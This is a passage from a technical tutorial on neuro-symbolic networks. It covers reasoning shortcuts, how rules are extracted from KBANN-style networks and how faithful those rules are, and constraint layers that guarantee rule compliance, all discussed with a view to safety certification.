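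The answers could not prevent this because inverting two bits never changes the exclusive-or. For example, a model that inverts the first two bits turns 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0, and both have an exclusive-or of 1. The researchers also tried requiring the model to reconstruct its input from the concepts. It learned to do so, but the concepts were still wrong. Reconstruction can stop a model from discarding information, but an inverted bit carries as much information as the original.

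In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato and colleagues trained models to add pairs of handwritten digits, with only the sums as labels. Shortcut concepts that gave correct sums for the digits 0, 1 and 2 failed completely when reused for sums with other digits or for multiplying the same digits. Accuracy in the old setting is therefore weak support for a safety case that relies on a concept in a new setting.

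### When shortcuts arise, and what can be done

A shortcut is possible whenever wrong concepts can yield the correct answer under the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that a model then cannot learn which concepts are right from accuracy alone, and that the problem affects many architectures beyond DeepProbLog, as long as the training error neither measures concept quality nor correlates with it. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example, a model must label two images of digits so that the labels add up to 3, and it can do so while labeling every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1.

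Such a rule only weakly constrains the labels. With the digits 0 to 3, the model can give 0 any of four labels, which fixes the label for 3, and can give 1 any of four labels, which fixes the label for 2. So 16 labellings satisfy the rule on every valid pair, and only one of them is correct. A developer who knows the rules can do this kind of analysis before training.

In the same example, if the model must also get the product of the two digits right, only four labellings remain. If someone also labels a few images of 0 and 1 by hand and the model learns them correctly, only one remains. Additional tasks help only if they rule out some of the remaining labellings, while labels for the concepts address the cause directly. Labelling concepts takes experts' time, however, and a model that fits the labelled images can still misread unusual ones.

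Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, likewise attribute shortcuts to training with the answers but not the true concepts. They propose using prototypes, which are representative points for each concept, and having the model compare inputs with them. A prototype gives the model evidence about a concept from a source other than the final answer, but it has to represent the intended concept well, including its rare forms.

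Unlike these models, a KBANN network starts with rule units that have the intended meaning, so training does not have to discover the right concepts from scratch. The penalty on distance from the initial weights also favors keeping those concepts. But training can change the rules as well as the concepts, so there are more ways to reach the same answer. If the facts come from a camera, as in the stacking example, the component that turns the image into "glass top" or "cracked" before the first rule applies can also use shortcuts.

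The most direct check is to label the intermediate conclusions on a separate set of examples and compare the labels with the units' outputs. For the robot, engineers could test which tables are fragile and see whether the "fragile" unit's output matches, including when the box is light and an error in that unit would not affect the final answer. This is practical for tables, but the correct labels are less clear for the promoter theory's "conformation" condition, which has weak biological support.

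## Reading rules back out of the trained network

Labelled examples can show whether the "fragile" unit still tracks fragility, but not which conditions now switch it on. To review the network's logic, an engineer needs those conditions in readable form, and the third premise of the certification argument requires that form to match what the network computes.

Researchers obtain rules from a trained network in two main ways. Decompositional methods turn each unit's weights and bias into a rule. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit a readable model, often a decision tree, to its outputs on a set of inputs. In *From MLPs to Logic*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie describe decompositional methods as highly faithful but computationally demanding, and pedagogical methods as easier to scale and usable with any architecture. Only decompositional methods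 can benefit from KBANN's starting point, because pedagogical methods never examine the hidden units that began as rules.

Engineers can easily measure the fidelity of extracted rules, because they only have to compare the rules' answers with the network's and don't need to know which answers are right. But the result depends on which inputs they try. A promoter sequence has 57 positions with four possible letters each, so there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs, and Towell and Shavlik had 106. Rules that agree with the network on all 106 could still disagree with it on most of the others. Showing that the rules are equivalent to the network, meaning that they agree on every possible input, takes a proof or a complete enumeration.

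### Searching for subsets

The older decompositional approach, which Saito and Nakano used in 1988 and Fu in 1991, looks for sets of links that are enough to switch a unit on. Suppose a unit A has links of weight 4 from B, C and D, a link of weight −4 from E, and a bias of 6. B and C together contribute 8, which exceeds the bias, but if E is also true the total drops to 4. So B and C are enough only when E is false. B, C and D together contribute 12, which is enough even if E is true. Going through all the combinations and deleting the redundant ones leaves four rules:

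```
A :- B, C, D.
A :- B, C, not E.
A :- B, D, not E.
A :- C, D, not E.
```

As long as every input is exactly 0 or 1, these rules are equivalent to the unit. But the number of combinations doubles with every extra link. Four links have 16 subsets, 20 links have about a million, and the 228 links into a level-1 unit of the promoter network have about 4 × 10⁶⁸. Saito and Nakano therefore allowed at most four antecedents per rule, but they still extracted more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 output units.

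For comparison, Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, which limits the number of rules per unit instead of their length. It produced about 300 rules for each DNA task. With any such limit, the rules are no longer guaranteed to be equivalent to the network, since the search may stop before it finds a combination that matters.

The four rules above all follow from the condition that at least three of "B", "C", "D" and "not E" must hold. Towell and Shavlik noticed that subset search often produced families of rules like these, and they designed a method that looks for the M-of-N rule directly.

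### The M-of-N method

The method assumes that links with similar weights are interchangeable. If three antecedents each contribute about 6, it matters how many are true but not which ones. Towell and Shavlik illustrate this with a unit Z that has a bias of 10.9 and seven incoming links. The links from A, C and F have weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and those from B, D, E and G have weights between 1.0 and 1.2.

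1. **Cluster.** The method starts with each link in a group of its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Z ends up with two groups, {A, C, F} and {B, D, E, G}.
2. **Average.** Every link takes the average weight of its group, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. **Eliminate.** The method drops groups that make no difference. The small group can contribute at most 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. With one of A, C and F true, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, still below the bias. With two true, it is at least 12.2, above the bias without any help. The small group can never change the outcome, so it goes.
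4. **Retrain the biases.** The weights stay frozen while backpropagation adjusts the biases, to repair any damage from the first three steps. Z needs no repair.
5. **Read off the rule.** Z is true if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are true) exceeds 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** One true antecedent gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of A, C and F".

Seven yes-or-no inputs have only 128 combinations, and the extracted rule matches the original unit on all of them if an activation above ½ counts as true.

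If the bias were 10.3, one of A, C and F together with all four of the other inputs would give 10.5, enough to switch Z on. The calculation in step 3 would then keep the small group, but the method's second, heuristic test drops any group that makes no difference to the output on any training example. If no training example had that combination, this test would drop the group and the rule would again be "at least 2 of A, C and F". That rule would be wrong for 3 of the 128 combinations, although its fidelity on the training examples would still be 100%.

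Averaging can also change an answer. Towell and colleagues describe a unit with a bias of 10, three weights of about 6.1, and four smaller weights of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. The extracted rule replaces each of the smaller weights with 3.2. When only the inputs with weights 3.5, 3.3 and 3.3 are true, the original unit's total is 10.1, just above its threshold of 10, but the rule's total is 9.6, which is below it. The error is small and affects a single combination of inputs, but a large network has many such units, and the small differences can add up.

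Extraction also introduces errors by treating every unit as either fully on or fully off. In the first example, where Z has a bias of 10.9, turning on one of A, C and F and all four small inputs gives Z a total input 0.4 below its bias. The rule treats Z as false, but its activation is 0.40. Suppose two alternatives of a disjunction both have this activation, each with a weight of 4, and the disjunction has a bias of 2. It then receives an input of 3.2 and its activation is 0.77, so it is true in the network but false under the extracted rules. To reduce this problem, Towell and Shavlik make the logistic function steeper in step 4, so that it behaves more like a hard threshold.

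The steeper function and the retrained biases belong to a new, simpler network. Towell and Shavlik's claim that the rules from step 5 re-express the network exactly holds only for this simplified network, not for the original trained one. They write that there is no way to limit the kinds of differences between extracted rules and a reasonably complex network without copying every unit and all its links. The rules can omit some of the network's conclusions and add others, mostly because of the combined effect of many weak links.

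### The 1993 experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters and splice junctions with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. They compared the M-of-N rules with the network they came from, with subset search, and with three programs that produce rules without a neural network: EITHER, C4.5 and LINUS. C4.5 builds decision trees from the examples alone and turns them into rules. LINUS also uses C4.5, but gives it the conclusions of the experts' rules as extra features.

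On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than those of all four other methods and did not differ significantly in accuracy from the network. On splice junctions, the network, the M-of-N rules, C4.5 and LINUS were statistically indistinguishable, while subset search did much worse. EITHER could not be run on this problem because it does not accept rules with negation.

The M-of-N rule sets were also short, with fewer rules than the biologists' originals and about as many antecedents. Subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters. The published M-of-N set for promoters has nine rules, although some are hard to read. One of them makes minus-35 true if the following total exceeds 10:

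4.0 × (matches with `TTGAT` from −36) + 1.5 × (matches with `TCC` from −34) − 1.5 × (matches with `RGAGG` from −36)

Matching three of the five letters in `TTGAT` gives 12, which is enough unless the sequence also contains letters that count against it. The original rules needed this loosening. The rule also counts a T at position −32 as 4.0 and a C as only 1.5, although all four of the biologists' minus-35 patterns have a C there. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky", though far easier to understand than a network with 3,000 links.

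The top rule also lost its conformation condition and is now `promoter :- minus-10, minus-35`. EITHER also dropped the conformation rules, and LINUS rarely used them, so Towell and Shavlik conclude that the examples give them little support. Findings like this make extraction useful to an expert, even if the extracted rules do not match the network perfectly.

A safety argument does depend on the match. The fidelity figures below are for training examples only:

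| Task | Method | Overall agreement | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | Subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | Subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(The 99% cannot be quite right, since an overall figure has to lie between the two figures to its right.)

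The last column matters most for certification. When the network misclassified a promoter or non-promoter, the M-of-N rules repeated the mistake only 10% of the time. Since there are only two classes, they were right the other 90%. If the same were true of the stacking robot, the extracted rules would correctly classify most of the dangerous placements that the network wrongly accepts. An engineer who studied the rules would therefore miss those errors, and the robot would still break the table.

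Towell and Shavlik found a cleaner example of the same effect in the MONK's problems, an artificial benchmark that describes figures by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. There are only 432 possible figures, so all of them can be checked. In the first problem, a figure belongs to the category if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red.

The researchers built networks from damaged versions of the correct rules and trained them on increasing numbers of examples. In all but one of the cases they plotted, the M-of-N rules extracted from a network classified all 432 figures correctly after fewer training examples than the network itself needed. At that point the network classified its training examples perfectly but still misclassified some other figures, because weak links had picked up accidental patterns. Extracting the rules removed those links.

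When extracted rules correct some of the network's errors, that helps someone who wants good rules. Towell and Shavlik present this as an advantage, saying that extraction reduces overfitting, the tendency to learn accidents of the training data. But the rules misdescribe the network on every input where they correct it.

### Why the network has to start from rules

Towell and Shavlik say the method works only on knowledge-based networks, because randomly initialised ones violate its assumptions. Link weights in a KBANN network start at 4, −4 or near 0, and training tends to leave them in loose groups that the first step can find. Randomly initialised weights don't start in such groups, so averaging them could change a unit's behaviour a great deal.

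The assumption that units are nearly on or off also depends on the starting point. Towell and colleagues found that it almost always held for units that came from rules, but held less reliably for the extra units they had added for splice junctions. They sometimes had to steepen the logistic function of those units gradually during training before they could extract rules. The resulting rules were fairly stable. In a typical set, 14 of the 20 antecedents appeared in at least six of the other nine training runs.

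The names of the rules come from the experts' theory as well. Without these names, an extracted rule might be that hidden unit 7 is active when at least three of units 2, 4, 5 and 9 are. Towell and Shavlik recognise that a large change in a unit's meaning makes the extracted rules hard to understand, and suggest that the system at least flag such rules for review.

Knowledge-based networks therefore have an advantage on the third premise, because they make it possible to extract readable rules quickly. But the method still does not prove that the rules match the network.

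### Rules with a proof

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* instead uses validity-interval analysis, which assumes nothing about what the hidden units mean or whether they are close to fully on or fully off. Every rule the method accepts provably holds for the network.

The method tests a proposed rule by assuming that it is false and looking for a contradiction. For example, the "unsafe" unit has two weights of 6 and a bias of 9, and its inputs, "fragile" and "heavier", can now take any value between 0 and 1. The proposed rule is that the output is above ½ whenever both inputs are at least 0.9. If the rule were false, some pair of inputs in that range would give an output of at most ½, which means a net input of at most 9. Since "fragile" contributes at least 5.4, "heavier" could contribute at most 3.6, so its value could be at most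 0.6. This contradicts the requirement that it be at least 0.9, so the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

If the rule required only 0.7 for each input, the same calculation would cap "heavier" at 0.8. Values from 0.7 to 0.8 would remain possible, so the method would find no contradiction. The rule would in fact be false, because the output is 0.35 when both inputs are 0.7.

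In a larger network, the method gives every unit an interval of possible activations and narrows the intervals layer by layer, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. It computes each bound with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If any interval becomes empty, the rule is proved. The method never proves a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one because it treats the layers separately and so may consider combinations of activations that no input can produce.

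To find rules worth proving, Thrun starts with the network's answer for a single input and widens the range around that input step by step, as long as he can prove that every input in the range gets the same answer. One can also start with a broad claim, such as "every input is safe", and split it into narrower claims until each can be proved.

Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. Some joint settings would drive the arm into the table it stands on. One extracted rule classifies a setting as safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5° and the third at no more than 27.3°, whatever the other joints do. That rule alone covers 17.1% of all possible settings. Covering the rest is much harder:

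| Number of rules | Share of joint settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The rules become narrower as they approach the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. The settings still uncovered after 10,000 rules therefore tend to be those with the tip close to the table, where an error is most likely to cause a collision. Thrun points out that no finite number of these rules can cover everything, because each describes a box and the boundary is curved.

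Also, the proofs establish only that the network predicts a safe position for every setting in the box. If the network has learned the arm's geometry slightly wrong, the arm can still hit the table at a setting covered by a proved "safe" rule.

### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, asks how much computation checking extracted rules takes in the worst case. He knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Thrun's method does so. His results concern networks with hard-threshold units or with ReLU units, which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For these networks, checking whether a rule, including an M-of-N rule, holds for every input is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but nobody knows a method that can always rule out counterexamples in a reasonable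 time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof for ReLU networks builds a network from a logical formula. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network outputs 1 if the input represents true and false values that satisfy the formula, and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A method that could check any rule quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether any formula can be satisfied, which is a standard hard problem.

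This is the worst case, and some rules are easy to check. For example, checking a unit with seven yes-or-no inputs takes only 128 evaluations. But developers can't count on an efficient check for whatever network training produces.

Wurm also proves that a finite set of such rules can determine the exact numerical output of a ReLU network for every input only if the output is constant. Where the output rises gradually, a rule can at most confine it to a range over some region, so a slightly different network could satisfy the same rules. The theorem is less of an obstacle for classifiers like KBANN's, where only the category matters. When the inputs are a fixed number of yes-or-no facts, a finite list of rules can always give the category for every combination. But as *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) observes, a set of rules that describes a network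 exactly "may contain too many rules to be understandable".

Thrun had already doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both accurate and compact. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) were more optimistic. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* reported that very high fidelity is achievable on standard examples and real applications.

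### A flight-control network

In 2004, a NASA-funded project tried using rule extraction to help verify a network in a safety-critical system. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias worked on a flight controller that NASA had tested on a modified F-15. One of its networks kept learning in flight so that the controller could adapt if, for example, a control surface failed. Ordinary software checks do not account for a program that changes after its release.

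This network, which did not start from rules, divides the space of possible inputs into cells, each made up of the inputs closest to one reference point. The researchers wrote one rule per cell, using the smallest and largest values of each variable among the training examples in that cell. For example, one rule applies when the speed is between Mach 0.739 and 0.774 and the altitude, angle of attack and sideslip are also within narrow ranges. It then gives a range for each of four quantities that describe how the aircraft responds.

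They first tested the method on a classic data set of 150 iris flowers. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the classifications, which left 27 disagreements on a very simple task. They had not yet settled on a way to measure how accurate the rules were for the flight data, which came from a simulator.

The boxes fit the cells only roughly because the cells have slanted edges. The paper prints three rules for one network, and none of them covers a speed of Mach 0.7739, which falls between the ranges in the first and second rules. The network still assigns such an input to a cell and produces an answer.

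Darrah and colleagues proposed several uses for the rules. Reviewers could compare the ranges with the written requirements to see whether a badly chosen starting point had led the network to accept values outside the aircraft's operating limits. They could also compare neighbouring cells to see whether the outputs change smoothly, and repeat the extraction during flight tests to track how the network changes. These are sensible ways to find problems, and a reviewer who finds one can confirm it on the network itself.

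The researchers also suggested checking the rules with formal methods such as a model checker, a program that searches all possible states of a system for violations of a property. That step would be much weaker, because a proof about the rules would not apply to the network wherever the two disagree, and the only fidelity the researchers had measured was 82%. Since the network learns in flight, even a perfect set of rules would describe it only at the moment of extraction.

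### Extraction in 2026

Alsowail and colleagues use the black-box approach. They trained an ordinary network on each of two medical data sets, fitted a decision tree to its answers, and converted the tree into rules. These are the accuracies they report:

| Data set | Network | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

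They define fidelity and list it among the measures they report, but they give no value for it. The accuracies give a rough range, because with two categories the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. On the breast-cancer data, the full set of rules must disagree with the network on at least 5% of the test cases, and could disagree on up to 17% if their errors never coincide. For diabetes, the range is 5% to 51%, so rules can be about as accurate as the network and still have very low fidelity.

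Choosing the final rules did not test agreement with the network either. Alsowail and colleagues selected them by their Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each rule contributes to the output of the compiled rules, averaged over all combinations of the other rules. A rule can strongly influence that output even if the original network behaves differently. In a separate experiment, they removed rules one at a time and in groups, and dropped three whose removal raised accuracy, which favours agreement with the correct diagnoses rather than with the network. The remaining rules numbered 11 for breast cancer, with 92% accuracy, and 28 for diabetes, with about 73%.

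Alsowail and colleagues, however, compile the rules into a second network, whose structure the rules determine, and use it instead of the original to make predictions. The rules therefore don't need to match the original network. They claim an "exact translation" of the trained network into logic, but later make clear that the decision tree only approximates the network and that only the conversion from the tree to the rules is exact.

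### Carrying a safety claim over to the network

Suppose an engineer proves that the rules extracted from the stacking robot's network classify every placement of a heavier box on a fragile table as unsafe. The proof applies to the network only for placements where the rules and the network are known to agree. High average fidelity is weak evidence that they agree on dangerous placements, which may be rare in the sample. Testing those placements directly gives better evidence. An engineer who draws 3,000 of them at random and finds no disagreement can be 95% confident that the rules and the network disagree on fewer than one in a thousand such placements, as long as the sample resembles what the robot will encounter.

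An engineer can remove the remaining doubt without proving full equivalence, by proving only that the network never outputs "safe" for a placement that the rules classify as unsafe. But an engineer who can prove this could probably prove the safety property for the network directly, which solvers can attempt without extracted rules.

The other option is to run the rules in the finished system instead of the network. The engineer then analyses the same rules that the robot uses. This would not have measurably reduced accuracy on Towell and Shavlik's two DNA tasks, but it reduced accuracy by two to five percentage points on the two medical data sets.

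## Rules that training cannot break

Instead of replacing the trained network with the rules extracted from it, an engineer can keep the network and build selected rules into a part that training cannot alter. This guarantees by construction that those rules hold for every input and every setting of the trainable weights. A rule that only sets KBANN's starting weights has no such guarantee, because training can revise it. Neither does a rule added to training as a penalty, because training can improve accuracy on some inputs while violating the rule on others.

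### Freezing the experts' rules

KBANN adds no links to its definitional rules, and training does not change their weights and biases. Towell and Shavlik suggest such a rule for the concept of a blot in backgammon, a lone checker that the opponent can hit. The game defines what a blot is, so no training example could refute the rule.

A frozen unit always computes the same function of its inputs, but that does not secure the network's answer. Take a shortened version of the splice-junction rule:

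`site :- pattern, not stop.`

KBANN gives "pattern" a weight of 4, "stop" a weight of −4, and the "site" unit a bias of 2. Suppose the rules for "stop" are definitional and the rule for "site" is not. When both inputs are 1, the net input to "site" is 0 and its activation is 0.12, so the network reports no site. If training changes the weight on "stop" to −1, the net input rises to 3 and the activation to 0.73. The network then reports a site that the experts' rule forbids, even though training did not change the unit for "stop".

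Freezing "site" as well closes the gap. Its activation then exceeds ½ only if 4 × pattern − 4 × stop is more than 2. Since "pattern" can't exceed 1, this can't happen when "stop" is above ½, whatever training does to the units below "pattern". The guarantee therefore requires freezing the weights and biases from the facts through "stop" to the output, while everything else can learn. The drawback is that "site" has no links to units other than "pattern" and "stop", so any new evidence has to reach it through "pattern".

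### Enforcing a hierarchy at the output

More recent methods put the fixed part at the end of an otherwise ordinary network. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) does this for class hierarchies, where anything in a class must also belong to the classes above it. For example, the stacking robot's experts might say that every cracked glass table is a glass table and every glass table is fragile. A plain network with one output per class can break the second rule by classifying an object as a glass table but not as fragile.

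Their max constraint module replaces the output for each class with the largest output among that class and all its subclasses:

| Class | Network's output | Module's output |
|---|---|---|
| cracked glass | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| glass | 0.4 | max(0.4, 0.7) = 0.7 |
| fragile | 0.2 | max(0.2, 0.4, 0.7) = 0.7 |

This always works because adding a number to a list cannot lower its maximum. The maximum for "glass" covers every output that the maximum for "cracked glass" covers, plus one more, and the maximum for "fragile" adds another, so the outputs never decrease on the way up the hierarchy. Whatever threshold the engineer chooses, if "glass" passes it, "fragile" does too. This holds for any values the network produces, so training cannot break it.

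The module has no trainable weights, and the work for each class does not depend on the depth of the hierarchy, but it requires a change in training. Suppose a training example shows a fragile wooden table, and the network gives "glass" 0.3 and "fragile" 0.1. The module raises "fragile" to 0.3 because "glass" is a subclass of it. With ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative is −1.9 for "glass" and 0 for "fragile", so training would increase the output for "glass" even though the table is wooden. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore use a modified error, in which a subclass's output counts toward a positive class only if the example belongs to that subclass. The derivatives become 1.4 and −10, so training lowers "glass" and raises "fragile".

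They tested the method on 20 data sets, mostly about gene functions, and it scored best on 17. On eight of the gene-function data sets, they also measured the effects of the module and the modified error separately. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A network corrected only after training averaged 0.225 on the validation data. Training with the module raised this to 0.237, and adding the modified error raised it to 0.241. All three versions obey the hierarchy, so the experiment compares ways of enforcing it and doesn't show whether an unconstrained network would score higher. *GHiML* (2026), a paper on classifying images of the seabed, still calls the method the predominant one for such hierarchies.

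The next year, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, extended the module to rules with several conditions, some of them negated. In one of their examples, an image that shows the abdomen, but not its middle or upper part, must show the lower abdomen. The module takes the smallest value among a rule's conditions, counting a negated label of value v as 1 − v, and raises the conclusion to that value if it is lower. For the robot's rule `unsafe :- fragile, heavier`, if the network gives "fragile" 0.9, "heavier" 0.8 and "unsafe" 0.1, the module raises "unsafe" to 0.8.

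The layer takes time proportional to the number of rules, provided that no class depends on its own negation, directly or through other rules. Otherwise, there may be no smallest set of classes to add, or several, and finding one can take exponential time. Every rule concludes that some class is present, so predicting all classes at once satisfies every rule. An engineer therefore cannot state in this language that two classes never occur together without adding a class for the absence of one of them.

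### Removing the forbidden answers

Semantic probabilistic layers accept a wider range of rules. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, allow any propositional formula over the output labels, and the formula may also refer to discrete inputs. The layer assigns a probability to each complete combination of labels y for an input x:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

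Here q is the probability from the trained part, and c is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it does not. Z is the total of q · c over all combinations, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a network gives "glass" a probability of 0.7 and "fragile" 0.2, treats them as independent, and must obey the rule that glass tables are fragile:

| Glass | Fragile | Before the layer | After the layer |
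|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| yes | no | 0.56 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| no | no | 0.24 | 0.55 |

The layer's most probable answer is that the table is neither glass nor fragile. Given the same two outputs, the max constraint module would raise "fragile" to 0.7, and its answer would be a fragile glass table. Both answers obey the rule, but only the second would make the robot careful. In practice the raw outputs would differ, because training would adapt each network to its own layer. Still, the rule alone doesn't determine how a layer resolves a conflict.

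A hundred yes-or-no labels have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the layer can't go through them one by one. Ahmed and colleagues first compile the rule into a circuit, a graph of sums and products that shares repeated parts. The layer can then compute Z in time proportional to the product of the sizes of the circuits for q and c. This is fast if the rule has a compact circuit, but not every rule does. An older layer, MultiplexNet, requires the rule to be written as a list of alternatives, and Ahmed and colleagues say their pathfinding tasks would need trillions of them.

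Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with the max constraint module on twelve hierarchical tasks, counting an answer as right only if every label was right. Their layer did significantly better on eleven. Both methods always obeyed the hierarchy, but on the eight gene-function tasks neither got every label right for more than 8% of the test examples.

### Restricting the weights

Some requirements concern only the direction in which an output may change when an input changes. For instance, replacing a box with a heavier one should never make a placement look safer. A network is monotonic in an input if increasing that input, with the others unchanged, never lowers the output.

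One can guarantee that a heavier box never lowers the network's output by allowing only non-negative weights on every link along the paths from the input for how heavy the box is to the output. Training can adjust an unrestricted number v and use v² as the weight, so no update can make the weight negative. Because the logistic function rises with its net input, a heavier box can then only raise the units it reaches or leave them unchanged, in every layer up to the output.

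In a KBANN network, this restriction would stop training from turning "fragile" into evidence that a placement is safe. But it guarantees only the direction of an effect, not its size, so training could still reduce the weight to 0. A network that answers "safe" to everything is also monotonic.

Monotonic networks need no extra computation when they run. Their rules can only list inputs and whether each should push the output up or down, and the way the networks are built also limits what they can learn. If the hidden units are ReLUs and the output is a weighted sum of them, the predicted bend of a tabletop can grow at a steady or increasing rate as the box on it gets heavier, but it can never level off. Such a network could not learn that a sturdy frame eventually stops the bending. Logistic hidden units avoid this particular problem because they level off themselves.

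### Losses that reward obedience

A less strict approach leaves the network's structure unchanged and adds a term to the training error that grows when the outputs conflict with a rule. Semantic loss, a well-known example, treats the labels as independent, computes the probability that they satisfy the rule, and penalises the network when that probability is low. In the glass table example, this probability is 0.44, the same value as Z in the semantic probabilistic layer. The layer divides by this value to remove every violation, while training with the loss only tends to increase it.

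Other losses translate the rule into fuzzy logic, where truth values lie between 0 and 1. The penalty can then depend on the rule's wording. If "and" means multiplication and "fragile" has the value 0.6, then "fragile and fragile" has the value 0.36, although it means the same as "fragile". *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) points out that semantic loss avoids this problem, because it depends only on which combinations of labels the rule permits.

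Logic Tensor Networks also use graded truth values, but they apply them to first-order logic, so their rules can contain variables, unlike KBANN's. Alsowail and colleagues say these networks enforce safety constraints efficiently during training. This does not guarantee that the finished network will always satisfy the constraints, because a high average truth value can hide individual failures. For example, an average of 0.99 over 1,000 placements could include ten complete violations.

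Ahmed and colleagues measured how often networks trained with such losses still break the rules. In the first of their tasks, a network had to find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its links missing, and its output had to form a connected path. In another, it saw how a person ranked six kinds of sushi and had to predict their ranking of four more. The last task was to find the cheapest route across a 12 × 12 map from the video game Warcraft II. The middle column of the table follows from their figures, since every right answer obeys the rule:

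| Task | Method | Right | Obeys the rule but wrong | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Plain network | 5.6% | 1.4% | 93.0% |
| Grid paths | Semantic loss | 28.5% | 46.7% | 24.8% |
| Grid paths | Semantic loss with entropy term | 30.1% | 61.5% | 8.4% |
| Grid paths | Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6% | 62.4% | 0% |
| Sushi | Plain network | 1.0% | 1.7% | 97.3% |
| Sushi | Semantic loss | 15.0% | 54.8% | 30.2% |
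| Sushi | Semantic loss with entropy term | 18.2% | 77.8% | 4.0% |
| Sushi | Semantic probabilistic layer | 20.8% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Warcraft | Plain network | 55.0% | 1.9% | 43.1% |
| Warcraft | Semantic loss | 59.4% | 1.8% | 38.8% |
| Warcraft | Semantic probabilistic layer | 78.2% | 21.8% | 0% |

The losses help a lot on the two small tasks, but on the Warcraft maps semantic loss still leaves 39% of the routes broken. The guaranteed layer has no violations and gets the most answers right on every task. It is also less risky in a new setting, because a measured violation rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining networks with symbolic solvers, reports that purely neural solvers keep violating constraints on unfamiliar kinds of problem, even with more computing time per problem.

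The table also shows a drawback of guarantees. On the Warcraft maps, simply checking whether the route is connected would catch 43.1 of every 45 mistakes the plain network makes. The layer makes about half as many mistakes, but the check catches none of them, so anyone who relied on it would lose that warning. Ahmed and colleagues reply that the layer's wrong routes are still usable and nearly as efficient as the best ones. That is a good answer for a route across a map, but not for a yes-or-no question such as whether a table will hold a box.

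### Larger problems and solvers

Until recently, exact guarantees were practical only for fairly small problems. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) report that on 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, the existing exact methods timed out, while the approximate ones produced valid routes less than 7% of the time. Their layer always produced valid routes.

CASPER settles the output variables one at a time, in an order the user chooses. For each variable, it finds the values the rules permit, given the values already fixed, and picks the one to which the network gave the highest probability. It shifts the probabilities just enough to make that value the most probable. In one of the paper's examples, a network gives three colours probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the rule requires the first. CASPER changes these to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, which keeps the result close to the network's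 prediction and lets training pass errors back through the layer.

A poorly chosen value for an early variable could leave a later one with no permitted value. To prevent this, CASPER derives extra rules before training, working backwards from the last variable. This step has to consider combinations of rules that conflict, so some of the computation moves from running the network to preparing it, and for some rule sets the list of derived rules could become very long.

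The order chosen for settling the labels can change the answer. Take the network that gives "glass" 0.7 and "fragile" 0.2. If CASPER settles "glass" first, it sets that label to "yes", and the rule then forces "fragile" to "yes". If it settles "fragile" first, it sets that label to "no", and the rule forces "glass" to "no". An engineer who uses such a layer for safety therefore has to justify the order as well as the rules.

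In the Sudoku experiments, Konathala and colleagues got 66% of the boards right with the layer, compared with 25% for the best other method that can handle problems of this size. The layer's outputs always satisfy its constraints, so the remaining 34% were wrong even though they broke no constraints.

Layers can also enforce rules about quantities. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) describes probabilistic algebraic layers. According to *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2026), these layers guarantee that algebraic constraints are satisfied even when the permitted region is not convex. In a non-convex region, a straight line between two permitted points can pass through forbidden ones, as with a robot arm that may move on either side of a post but not through it.

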